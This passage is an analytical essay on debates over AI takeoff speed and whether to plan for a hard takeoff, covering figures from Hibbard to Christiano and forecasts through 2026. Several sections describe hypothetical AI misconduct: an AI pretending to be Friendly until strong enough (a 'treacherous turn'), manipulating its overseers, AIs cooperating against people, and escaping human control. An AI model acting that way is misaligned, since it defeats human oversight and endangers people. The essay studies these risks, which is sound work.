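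Hibbard published his own design in 2001. In a passage that *Magical Categories* quotes, he proposed that simple machines first learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. Programmers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. He thought safety depended on an AI's values, and that programmers shouldn't try to control its reasoning. In 2003, he also wanted the public to monitor the people who taught young AIs, and wanted those teachers screened in the same way as people who control major weapons.

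Yudkowsky replied that an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard answered that this assumed a superintelligence worse than an ordinary person at telling humans from drawings. In *Two draft papers*, an email exchange between them, Yudkowsky said the problem applied to learning from examples and rewards in general, while Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had only given examples of systems that fail trivially.

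Hibbard was right that a superintelligence would know the difference between a person and a drawing, but it wouldn't necessarily care. If its training rewarded anything shaped like a smile, it might pursue that shape even though it understood that its programmers had meant something else. Hibbard's 2004 design deals with this better, because people keep telling the AI whether it has recognized happiness correctly. That could work over several years, provided the AI waits for people to answer and doesn't learn to manipulate them. In a takeoff lasting hours, the AI would be making decisions about things people hadn't had time to judge.

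The two sides later moved closer on regulation. In 2001, Yudkowsky expected any rules from Congress to be "completely unworkable", as Hibbard noted in his first critique. By 2010, Yudkowsky and colleagues were recommending research on international cooperation and avoiding an arms race, though they still thought a treaty to restrict AI would be hard to enforce.

### Goertzel's child and nanny

In 2010 Goertzel argued that researchers would need to experiment with early AI systems to develop a good theory of AI ethics. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he and Luke Muehlhauser, who was then running the Singularity Institute, discussed what this might involve. Goertzel's OpenCog project had built about half of its design by then. He expected the finished system to be childlike at first and thought that teaching it would be as important as programming it. He would give it goals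 that looked Friendly and a roughly humanlike design, then bring it up in a caring way as part of society.

Goertzel had also proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI well above human intelligence that wouldn't be built to rewrite itself radically. It would give people more time before anyone made something more powerful. Muehlhauser replied that advanced AIs would try to improve themselves because this would help them achieve their goals, so the Nanny's makers would have to solve the problem of stable goals anyway. Goertzel thought this argument applied mainly to separate AIs competing for resources.

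Muehlhauser's argument is stronger, because an AI with no rivals would still do its job better if it were more capable. But it would also need an opportunity to improve itself. If the Nanny were only somewhat more intelligent than the people running it, they might be able to keep it away from its own code for the few years Goertzel wanted it to provide.

Goertzel also doubted that any real AI could be extremely intelligent and stay fixed on a stupid goal, such as turning every molecule into an image of Mickey Mouse. He expected its goals to drift towards something more sensible as it interacted with the world. But if goals drift that easily, an AI brought up to be kind might drift away from kindness. He had designed a self-rewriting AI, GOLEM, that was meant to keep its original goals, but it needed too much computing power to be built.

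### Karnofsky's tool

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the Singularity Institute had neglected "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and shows it to the driver but doesn't steer the car. A far more powerful AI could likewise calculate which action would best serve some purpose and explain the result to a person, who would decide what to do. If the AI had misunderstood the purpose, the person would get a bad suggestion and could ignore it.

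Yudkowsky replied the following month that such an AI wouldn't automatically be safe. A driver cares about a few simple things, such as time and distance, so a route is easy to check. A plan to cure cancer might have millions of consequences, and the AI would have to choose which ones to mention. It couldn't choose well without knowing what people value, which is a large part of the Friendly AI problem.

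A tool also limits the speed of takeoff for as long as people review its advice before acting on it. If a person spends an hour on each of 1,000 proposed improvements, the review takes 125 eight-hour days. A rival that let its AI act directly could make the same changes in an afternoon. Karnofsky's proposal is therefore safest if progress is slow for some other reason, or if something prevents rivals from skipping the review.

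### What a slow takeoff doesn't change

More time makes individual mistakes less dangerous. Over a million changes, the AI needs a failure rate of about one in 100 million per change to have a 99 percent chance of keeping its goals. If people can catch and reverse 99 percent of the bad changes before they do harm, a rate of one in a million is enough. That rate is also far easier to confirm by testing.

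In a slow takeoff, the AI still has to keep its goals through the same number of rewrites, even if they take ten years instead of a day. It also still has to be honest, because an AI whose goals had gone wrong would have the same reason to pretend to be Friendly, and might keep pretending for longer. Tests on weaker systems can reveal mistakes that show up early, but they can't show what an AI would do once it could understand its own code or escape its operators.

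Competing AIs might check one another's work, and no single AI would have to act for everyone. But the AIs might also learn to cooperate against people, and their owners might be less careful in order to stay ahead. *Creating Friendly AI* already treated many AIs as a harder case for the designer, so a design for one Friendly AI would need additions in a slow takeoff, though some parts could be simpler.

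A slow takeoff would most weaken the demand that the first version work, because early AIs would be weak enough to switch off if their makers got them wrong. The demand would return if people ever gave one system more power than they could take back, but that may never happen if power stays divided among many AIs and governments.

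## Whether the fastest scenario deserved to be the planning default

Planning for a hard takeoff could be reasonable even if one was unlikely, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire. But some critics thought Friendly AI researchers took this precaution too far, neglecting likelier dangers and putting off useful experiments.

### The 0.1 percent argument

Yudkowsky supported his toll-bridge comparison with a calculation. An AI that controls a city's traffic is responsible for a few million drivers and pedestrians, while an AI with its own nanotechnology could affect billions of people and humanity's future. Yudkowsky wrote that, on plain arithmetic, a 0.1 percent chance of the nanotechnology AI should count for as much as the certainty of the traffic AI. About six billion people were alive in 2001, and 0.1 percent of that is six million, which is close to the number affected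 by the traffic AI.

He added that he didn't decide everything by arithmetic and meant only that the stakes matter too. The stakes are a good reason to plan for superintelligence, but they don't favour the fastest route to it. His example compares a superintelligence with a traffic controller, and an AI that took ten years to become superintelligent could affect just as many people as one that took ten hours. If a hard takeoff had a 10 percent chance and a slow one 60 percent, with six billion lives at stake in both, the same arithmetic would give the hard takeoff a weight of 600 million lives and the slow one 3.6 billion.

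The calculation also needs a justified probability. Yudkowsky used 0.1 percent as an illustration and thought the real chance was much higher. But if the stakes are large enough, almost any probability is enough to justify planning for a hard takeoff. If the future could hold 10^16 people, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing it is an expected loss of ten million lives, more than the number at stake with the traffic AI. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance for an event like this, so evidence about takeoff would hardly affect the decision.

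Other scenarios with billions of lives at stake deserve the same multiplication. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers AI that drives a century of technological progress in a few years, a pace that Yudkowsky's 2001 table would count as slow. The dangers it lists include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and races to grab resources in space. Any of these could force people into decisions that are hard to reverse, even if no AI went from human level to superintelligence in a week.

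Whether to plan for the fastest scenario also depends on how much work the preparation takes. Yudkowsky recommended overdesign "especially when it costs very little". For example, he expected the first AIs to run on ordinary multiprocessor computers, but wanted Friendliness to survive on chips prone to radiation errors. He thought this would be fairly easy once a self-modifying AI could write the code. This protection would do no harm in a slow takeoff.

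Other precautions would do harm. If a team treats every early AI as a possible hard takeoff, it can't run the experiments that would teach it the most if takeoff is slow. If it works in secret, outsiders can't find its mistakes. A research programme built for a single launch may also be poorly suited to handling thousands of weaker AIs that companies already sell.

### Work that can't wait

The best defence of the 2001 default is that in a hard takeoff, only the safety work that researchers had already finished would help. In a slow takeoff, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out, everybody will notice that something enormous is happening before the situation becomes desperate. Governments and companies could then spend far more on safety than a small nonprofit could in 2001.

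A researcher choosing what to work on could therefore compare scenarios like this:

value of early work = p × S × d

The expected number of lives saved by early work is the probability of the scenario, times the number of lives at stake, times the amount by which the work lowers the chance of disaster. Suppose the same number of lives is at stake at both speeds, and a hard takeoff has a 5 percent chance and a slow one 50 percent. A year of research might lower the risk by 1 percentage point in a hard takeoff but only 0.1 points in a slow one, because in a slow takeoff somebody else would probably have done the same work in time. The two scenarios then deserve equal effort, even though the slow one is ten times as likely.

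This is a much better argument than the one from stakes, but it depends on d being reasonably large in the hard case, and d may be close to zero. Researchers in 2001 didn't know what kind of AI people would build. Yudkowsky designed for a program that understands and edits its own code, while today's AI consists mostly of numbers that nobody can write by hand. If a hard takeoff began with an AI like today's, much of the early design work would not apply. The defence is strongest for problems that almost any design would have, such as how an AI can keep its goals while it changes itself.

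### Goertzel on possible and likely

In 2010, Ben Goertzel attacked the priorities of the Singularity Institute, where he had held the title of director of research. The institute had also helped pay for his OpenCog project in 2008. When he described OpenCog on his blog, commenters told him that building such an AI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially equivalent to killing everyone, and one compared it to the Holocaust.

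Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, stated the belief behind these comments as follows: building advanced AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He had found no clear argument for this anywhere, so he assembled one from four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
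- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly humanlike values could soon lose its respect for them.
- Hard takeoffs are fairly likely once AI reaches a certain level, and people would have little hope of stopping one.
- A hard takeoff that doesn't begin with a provably Friendly AI will probably produce one that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and was much less convinced by the others. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but didn't know how to estimate the odds. He considered one very unlikely before an AI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. He mainly objected that the institute's supporters had shown that something frightening was possible and then talked as if they had shown it was likely. He worried more about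 malicious people using early AIs for destruction, which he considered a more definite risk.

If each premise independently has a 70 percent chance of being true, the probability that all four are true is 24 percent. That supports Goertzel, because 24 percent is far from "highly likely". But it is also 240 times the 0.1 percent in Yudkowsky's calculation, and a 24 percent chance of extinction would justify an enormous amount of preparation.

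His objection works better against some conclusions than others. Anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea, he noted, should stop building advanced AI and stop publishing theory about how to build it, and the institute's own researchers were doing no practical work of that kind. If the idea were wrong, stopping would sacrifice a great deal, since he hoped AI would cure diseases and help people manage other dangerous technologies. Stopping therefore needs a better argument than "this might happen", though that is enough to justify paying a few people to study the problem.

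### Kruel's request for numbers

In November 2010, Alexander Kruel took up Goertzel's complaint on LessWrong. In *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (Kruel, 2010), he asked the Singularity Institute to explain why Friendly AI was its top priority and to give the probabilities it had used. He wanted it to compare a gradual, controllable development with an intelligence explosion, and AI with other threats to human survival. He also asked how dangerous a superintelligence would be without advanced nanotechnology, and what harm slowing AI research might do. He suggested as a model the way the economists Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok had explained their views on deflecting asteroids.

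One reader replied that nobody had any data, or would have any until AI had either destroyed humanity or turned out to be harmless. The reader argued that the institute could offer only order-of-magnitude guesses, which would give its opponents something to attack. Kruel answered that he wanted a formula with variables, so that people could put in their own guesses and see what followed. He wasn't asking for numbers that could pass academic review.

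This was a reasonable request, and publishing such a formula would have taken the institute little effort. Two people who disagree about priorities could use it to see that they might agree about the chance of a hard takeoff but disagree about whether early research would help. Goertzel expected a different benefit. In the comments, he predicted that the answers would vary so widely that they would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency.

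Other commenters debated the stakes argument. One said that an AI with a 99.9 percent chance of being safe still has a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone, which is morally the same as killing 6.5 million people. Another replied that if switching the AI on also has a 0.2 percent chance of saving everyone, refusing to switch it on is the greater crime. A further reply was that this argument fails if more work could improve the odds.

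That reply is right, because the choice is usually between now and later. If another year of work cut the chance of killing everyone from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, the delay would save about 3.3 million lives on average. Planners would have to compare this with the number of people the AI might have saved during that year. To do so, they need an estimate of how much the extra work would reduce the risk, which they can't get from the size of the stakes.

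Goertzel listed Bostrom, Hanson and Kurzweil among those who knew the institute's views and didn't accept the Scary Idea. One of Kruel's readers recalled that Bostrom put the chance of an existential disaster at around 20 percent if AI arrived by 2100, and the chance of AI arriving by then at about even. If this is accurate, Bostrom could reject the claim that disaster was "highly likely" and still regard AI as the largest known risk to human survival.

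### Hanson's case for waiting

In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (2017), Hanson wrote that AI risk had become "something of an industry". As far as he could tell, the main reason for society to worry about it already was still the sudden, local intelligence explosion he had debated with Yudkowsky. Yet he found almost no recent discussion of how likely such an explosion was, and he thought even Bostrom's *Superintelligence* basically assumed it.

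Without such an explosion, Hanson expected AIs to be like organizations. Companies, cities and nations are more powerful than individuals, and in his view smarter, but people mostly keep them under control without approving each action in advance or knowing their motives in detail. People harmed by a company can sue it, stop dealing with it, or get a government to act against it, so those who run it have good reason to keep it in order. Hanson saw no reason this would stop working for AI, and thought society should mostly wait until it understood what the systems looked like.

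Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that if an intelligence explosion made one AI stronger than everyone else combined, lawsuits and boycotts wouldn't stop it, and safety would depend on its original design. They disagreed mainly about how likely this was.

But a low probability isn't enough to justify waiting. In 2008 Hanson put the chance of a single AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful below 1 percent, and even half a percent is five times the figure in the 2001 calculation. His case for waiting has to depend on early work achieving little, which he argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview. He said that people would know more about the problem later, and that money spent on it now couldn't go to anything else. A donor who invested $1,000 at 5 percent a year would have about $4,300 after thirty years to spend on researchers, who might by then have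 real systems to study.

The comparison with organizations is weaker. A company consists of people who can resign, talk to the press or give evidence in court, and it would collapse if they all refused to work. An organization run by AIs might have none of these checks, and could slip out of human control without an intelligence explosion. Hanson accepted that something like this might happen gradually. He wrote that every generation loses control of the world to its successors, and he thought preventing this would be very hard and not obviously worthwhile. Anyone who wants people to stay in charge has a reason to worry about AI even in a slow takeoff, so his disagreement with AI safety researchers is partly about values.

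*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a LessWrong post drafted in response to Hanson in 2017, looked for grounds for urgency that don't depend on foom. A commenter suggested that the warning signs Hanson wanted to wait for might already have appeared, and cited Christiano as someone who didn't think foom very likely but still considered the work urgent. This is good evidence that foom wasn't everyone's reason for urgency, though it doesn't show how many people shared Christiano's.

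### Garfinkel on the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted the field of AI safety to keep growing but thought its arguments had received too little scrutiny. Donors had given millions of dollars and many people had changed careers, partly because of Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays. Garfinkel questioned these arguments in a 2018 talk, and at greater length in an interview with Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He found that hardly any sceptical experts had written point-by-point objections to the book or the essays.

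Garfinkel wasn't sure that one system would make the massive jump that arguments for a hard takeoff often described. Each year AI systems become able to do a few more human tasks. By the time one system can do all of them, it may already be far better than people at most, and it will probably share the world with many other powerful AIs. If those systems have a basic safety problem, people should by then have seen smaller failures caused by it. Garfinkel compared this to climate change, which governments have handled badly despite decades of warning but would have handled worse if the climate had changed completely overnight.

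He granted that most possible AI designs may be dangerous, much as in Goertzel's first premise, but doubted that we can infer from this which kind people will build. If an aeroplane has 100 windows that can each be open or closed, there are about 10^30 possible arrangements, and all but one have at least one window open. But it would be silly to predict that planes will fly with open windows, because engineers don't choose arrangements at random. The same reasoning applies to AI if developers can recognize a dangerous design and reject it. In a hard takeoff they may not get the chance, so this objection also depends partly on speed.

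Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separated two claims that people often treat as one: that human-level AI will emerge suddenly, and that its abilities will explode afterwards. He judged the sudden emergence less likely. If only the explosion is sudden, researchers will have years to experiment on fairly capable AIs first. They should then plan to learn as much as possible in those years, much as Goertzel recommended, and have safeguards ready before the explosion begins.

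Garfinkel still thought AI was among the best things to work on, because few people were working on it and it could plausibly go wrong in several ways. But he was uncomfortable telling people with good careers elsewhere that AI was vastly more important than everything else. He found some of the newer arguments more convincing than the old ones, though they consisted largely of a few recent blog posts.

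### Risks that don't need a hard takeoff

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) traces this change and describes three ways Bostrom's book relied on a sudden jump. The jump would let one AI gain a decisive advantage and prevent people from solving the problem by trial and error. It would also make a "treacherous turn" plausible, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, because with gradual progress weaker AIs would try the same thing and fail.

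Christiano and Grace then made a case for AI risk that didn't assume a sudden jump in AI capability. They argued that if companies and governments hand over more and more of the economy to AIs with slightly wrong goals, human values could gradually lose their influence. This risk depends on how much more capable AIs are than people, not on the lead one AI has over the others, which is what would give it a decisive advantage. Other writers worried about misuse and war, but Adamczewski noted that they had developed these arguments in less detail and that the risks were rarely large enough to threaten humanity's survival.

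| Reason for concern | Does it need a hard takeoff? |
|---|---|
| One AI overpowers the rest of the world | It needs a large lead, which a very fast takeoff makes much easier to get |
| People get no chance to learn from failures | Largely, because a slow takeoff allows failures while AIs are still weak |
| An AI hides its goals until it can win | Partly, because in a slow takeoff people might catch weaker AIs doing this |
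| AIs with wrong goals gradually replace human decisions | No |
| People use AI for attacks or repression | No |
| AI makes war between great powers more likely | No, though the fear of a rival's takeoff could start one |
| Competition wears away what people value | No |

Some readers of Adamczewski's summary doubted that a slow takeoff would be safe enough. One argued that people might notice an AI's bad goals early and keep using it anyway, because it was "aligned enough" to be useful. Another felt confident only about a takeoff lasting 200 years. This reader imagined that a faster one would bring decades of worsening accidents, with some countries banning the research and others speeding it up in the hope that smarter systems would help.

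The shift was also only partial. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* describes it as reduced confidence in a sudden takeoff, with the other basic assumptions still in place. One of Adamczewski's readers had the impression that many people who worked on the sudden scenario had never thought it more than 50 percent likely. They thought it likely enough to prepare for, which is all the defence based on timing requires.

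MIRI moved some way in the same direction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argued that a superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone. Their reasons are that developers can't choose the goals that training produces, and that people would lose a conflict with an AI far more capable than themselves. Neither reason requires the AI to become superintelligent in a week. But the argument assumes that the methods will still be inadequate when the AI arrives, so its conclusion is less certain if takeoff is slow and researchers have more time to improve them.

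Some readers doubted that MIRI's argument could work without an intelligence explosion. In *Why are we worried about ASI*, part of a discussion of MIRI's essay "The Problem", one reader complained of a bait and switch, saying that when asked about a slow takeoff, people listed smaller problems that society could handle as it handles other technologies. A reply pointed out that the essay included an intelligence explosion. MIRI evidently still expected one, even though its case for extinction requires only that superintelligence eventually arrive.

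### How many researchers believed it

Surveys show that many AI researchers take an intelligence explosion seriously, but not how many expect a hard takeoff. According to Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, 53 percent of respondents to a 2023 AI Impacts survey thought an explosion at least 50 percent likely. The survey's 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues. The explosion was defined as a feedback loop in which AI does most research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. At ten times today's pace, eight years of progress would take nearly ten months. A respondent could therefore answer "very likely" and still expect a takeoff that would count as slow in Yudkowsky's table.

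For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AIs building better AIs, faster each time, until people are no longer needed in the process. Their definition didn't specify how long this would take, and the researchers disagreed about the timing. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies.

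These 25 interviewees were also a selected group. The interviewers invited 182 people. They recruited seven of the 25 through published work on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and ten more through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews are useful for learning how informed researchers think about the risk, but they can't show what share of all AI researchers would agree.

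Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep AIs with advanced coding or research skills increasingly to themselves. Hanson's plan to wait and deal with problems as they appear assumes that outsiders can see them. If the most capable systems stay inside a few companies, a takeoff could last two years and still surprise everyone else. Early work on the fast scenario would then be worth more than the length of the takeoff suggests.

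### The scenario returns in 2026

By late 2026, the idea of a fast takeoff had spread well beyond the small circle that discussed it in 2001. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, quoted a comment by Ngo that much of the AI safety community was planning for an intelligence explosion within a few years. On 10 September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Christiano, long the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

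On 28 September, Chan and colleagues published a paper on what would happen if AI took over AI research. Their co-authors included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They cited Anthropic's report that AI was completing 26 percent of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. They warned that years of progress might fit into "months or less", and that a modest lead could become decisive. They also called such an explosion far from certain (Olson 2026, *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*). A shortage of computing power, slow training runs or diminishing returns might prevent it.

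Chan and colleagues argued for acting early because people may have no time to respond once an explosion begins, which is also the best argument for the 2001 default. But they recommended different work. Yudkowsky had tried to design an AI that would stay Friendly however fast it grew. Chan and colleagues wanted auditors inside AI companies, isolated computer networks for automated research, international agreements and possibly a speed limit on AI progress. The speed limit would make the fastest scenario less likely, whereas a Friendly AI design was supposed to work even if that scenario happened.

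Lambert (2026) didn't welcome the renewed attention. In *Where I stand on RSI*, he said that the competitive culture around the leading companies amplified any concern about AI. He recalled that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 hadn't arrived on schedule, and that some of those people had doubted that open AI models had a future. The 2001 argument leaves out the possibility that people who have heard several exaggerated warnings may ignore the next one. But a correct warning about a 5 percent chance of disaster will usually look exaggerated afterwards, because 19 times out of 20 the disaster doesn't happen.

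The economics blogger Noah Smith questioned more directly whether an intelligence explosion was the right thing to discuss at all. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), published in November, he wrote that almost every discussion of AI safety he encountered was about this one event and whether people should slow AI down to prevent it. Two months earlier, he had published a guest post sceptical that an explosion was likely.

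Whether to plan for the fastest scenario depends on the policy. If companies have to report how much of their research AI does, governments learn something useful whether AI takes three weeks or thirty years to surpass people. Reporting puts little burden on companies, so it is close to the kind of overdesign Yudkowsky recommended. A speed limit on AI progress has much larger drawbacks. If no intelligence explosion is coming, the limit delays new medicines and may achieve little, but if one is coming, it may be the only way to get enough time for anything else. A government would need some idea of how likely an explosion is before deciding whether to impose the limit.

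## How each side's predictions have fared

A direct test of Yudkowsky's default would require an AI that can do AI research without people. Observers could then measure how quickly it became superintelligent and see whether other projects kept up. No company had announced such an AI by early December 2026, so neither the forecast of a hard takeoff nor the forecast of a slow one has come true or failed.

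Progress before that point tests only the supporting claims. For example, if AI turns out to need enormous computing power, a small team is less likely to surprise the world, but a large company's AI might still improve itself within days.

Few of these claims came with a date or a probability. People who score them usually ask which view would have left its believers less surprised by later events. Zack Davis, a LessWrong contributor, objected to this method in a comment on Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). Almost anyone can explain afterwards why their own view made events less surprising, so scoring well by this method isn't the same as having a forecasting record.

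### Early dates

Good's ultraintelligent machine didn't arrive before 2000. Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence, from 2005 to 2030, is still open.

Yudkowsky's earliest dates were wrong. In an essay last revised in 1999, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He hoped superintelligence would come first, because he was almost certain that people would misuse nanotechnology. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, quotes this passage and a 2001 forecast that the Singularity Institute's own project would produce a final AI that would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or ...". Garfinkel writes that Yudkowsky "apparently" believed this.

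The institute was also developing Flare, a programming language for building a seed AI. In the documentation, it promised that programmers would solve problems in Flare that they couldn't realistically solve in any other language. By 2005 Yudkowsky had a newer theory of AI, which he thought might let a few brilliant people do the work. None of this led to a seed AI.

Garfinkel picked these examples because they were bad, and said that a full survey would look better. He later wrote that he should have either dropped his general claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he finished the nanotechnology essay, and he has disowned his work from before 2003. The failed dates are good evidence that he was overconfident about his own designs, but not much evidence about the speed of takeoff, since a seed AI that arrives decades late could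 still improve itself in hours.

Hanson's dates may turn out even worse. He asked researchers how far their fields had come towards human ability, and used the answers to support a timeline of about 300 years. Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogies, reported 5 percent progress in twenty years. At that rate the other 95 percent would take 380 years. In 2022, in the same discussion as Davis, Christiano gave an OpenAI model ten random puzzles of the type Mitchell had used, and it got nine right. It missed only the one that asked what "z" becomes if "a" becomes "ab". Short letter puzzles are only a small part of analogical reasoning, but progress on them was clearly faster than 5 percent every twenty years.

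### The 2008 debate

The 2023 review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went through the debate claim by claim and judged that Hanson had done slightly better. The table includes the main claims it scored and two that Christiano raised.

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2008–2011 | Hanson in 2008–2011 | Who looks right in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is hand-coded knowledge a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
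| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
| Can one general design learn many skills? | Yes | Skills need a lot of separate engineering | Yudkowsky |
| Does progress depend heavily on computing power? | Much less than on algorithms | Yes | Mostly Hanson |
| Can AI projects easily use one another's advances? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Mostly Hanson |
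| Who builds the most powerful AI? | Perhaps a very small team | A large industry | Hanson so far |

Hanson's clearest mistake was about Cyc, Lenat's database of hand-entered facts. He predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, but language models learned to use ordinary writing first. Davis also quoted Hanson calling it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence. Today's models don't match people at everything, but this approach has brought them much closer than "pure fantasy" implies.

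Yudkowsky has claimed credit for predicting that simple designs would learn a wide range of skills. The 2023 reviewer couldn't find a clear version of that prediction in the debate. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI able to do human-level biology research could learn many other jobs, which is a claim about breadth and doesn't require a simple design. Christiano still thought Yudkowsky had done unusually well on this question, and Hanson only about average.

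Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a person's could probably run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. AI instead came to use much more computing power. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program, used mostly old ideas, but its makers ran them on graphics chips, which let them train a much larger network in a week. According to one estimate in the comments on the review, between 2012 and 2020 algorithms became 44 times more efficient (about five and a half doublings), while the computing power used in a training run grew more than 10,000-fold (about thirteen doublings).

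A commenter objected that these figures don't show whether chips or algorithms were the bottleneck. Researchers in 2008 might have needed many years to work out what to do with modern chips, but if they had been given the recipe for a small language model, they might have had it working within a year. The objection is reasonable, and recent evidence supports it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms.

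But Kaplan's evidence doesn't support the prediction about desktop computers. Most Claude models from 2026 needed fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Even a run of 10^25 would take a computer doing 100 billion operations a second about three million years. Yudkowsky's estimate was for running a finished mind, and a better method might also greatly reduce the computation needed for training, though nobody has found one that reduces it enough for a desktop.

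The results on sharing are more disputed. One commenter thought Yudkowsky had won, because companies usually train each new language model from scratch and can't copy into it what another model has learned. Others replied that developers can average two language models if both started from the same partly trained one, or train one model on another's answers. Each side is partly right. Concepts inside separately trained models are hard to transfer, as Yudkowsky expected, but methods and answers spread easily, which matters more for whether one company can keep its lead.

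Christiano thought Yudkowsky's worst mistake was expecting a small team to take over the world. He argued that AI projects were already spending billions of dollars by 2022, and that nine people taking over the world looked even less plausible than it had in 2008. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that OpenAI had only about 30 employees when it released GPT-2. Christiano replied that far fewer than ten people had built GPT-2, but that it was nowhere near taking over the world. Ten months later, Davis counted almost 300 names on the list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view, though he still expected many small groups to be less than a year behind the leaders.

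### Christiano and Yudkowsky since 2021

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for something they could bet on before a takeoff. They found one good question, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8 percent and Yudkowsky at 16 percent or more.

AIs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was the better one. Both men were closer than the superforecasters, people with proven records of good prediction, who gave this outcome only a 2.3 percent chance in a 2022 tournament, according to *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026). But Yudkowsky's 16 percent was only twice the other forecast of 8 percent, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour him by only about two to one on questions like this.

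The result also wasn't a complete surprise, because Google DeepMind had reached the silver-medal standard a year earlier, one point short of gold. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. AI therefore took about 28 months to go from matching excellent secondary-school competitors to helping prove a conjecture that had been open since 1859. That is very fast, but Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter had suggested that AI might go from the village idiot to Einstein in a very short time, and he has since said that he was wrong about how long this would take. However, people were still designing the models throughout those 28 months, so this progress doesn't show how quickly an AI would improve if it did the designing.

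Christiano had also expected AI to earn a lot of money before it became overwhelmingly powerful. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds up the revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. This fits Christiano's picture well, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's, because he mostly avoided confident predictions about the years before a takeoff.

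Christiano's test for a slow takeoff requires a change in the growth of the world economy, and revenue on that scale hasn't yet changed it much. A company that earned $100 billion a year and grew eightfold annually would earn $6.4 trillion after two years, while world output is more than $100 trillion. World output has not come close to doubling in four years.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how smooth progress had been. In September 2021, Christiano told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating how big a jump AlphaGo had been, and asked whether he thought neural networks had caused a noticeable jump in the strength of chess programs too. Since then, language models have mostly improved in small steps. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought much larger training runs might cause very fast progress in 2025, but by August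 he had seen a modest acceleration and no very large jumps. This supports Christiano's view, though Yudkowsky never said the jump had to come this early.

### Is AI progress speeding up?

The evidence since then points more clearly to acceleration, but each measurement covers only part of AI progress.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. Most of the tasks are in software, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people METR times are skilled but new to the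 project, so someone who knew it would usually be faster.

By Greenblatt's figures, the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but the doubling time fell to about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 110 days (3.6 months) and found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to 2,000 hours, a person's working year, in about 22 months.

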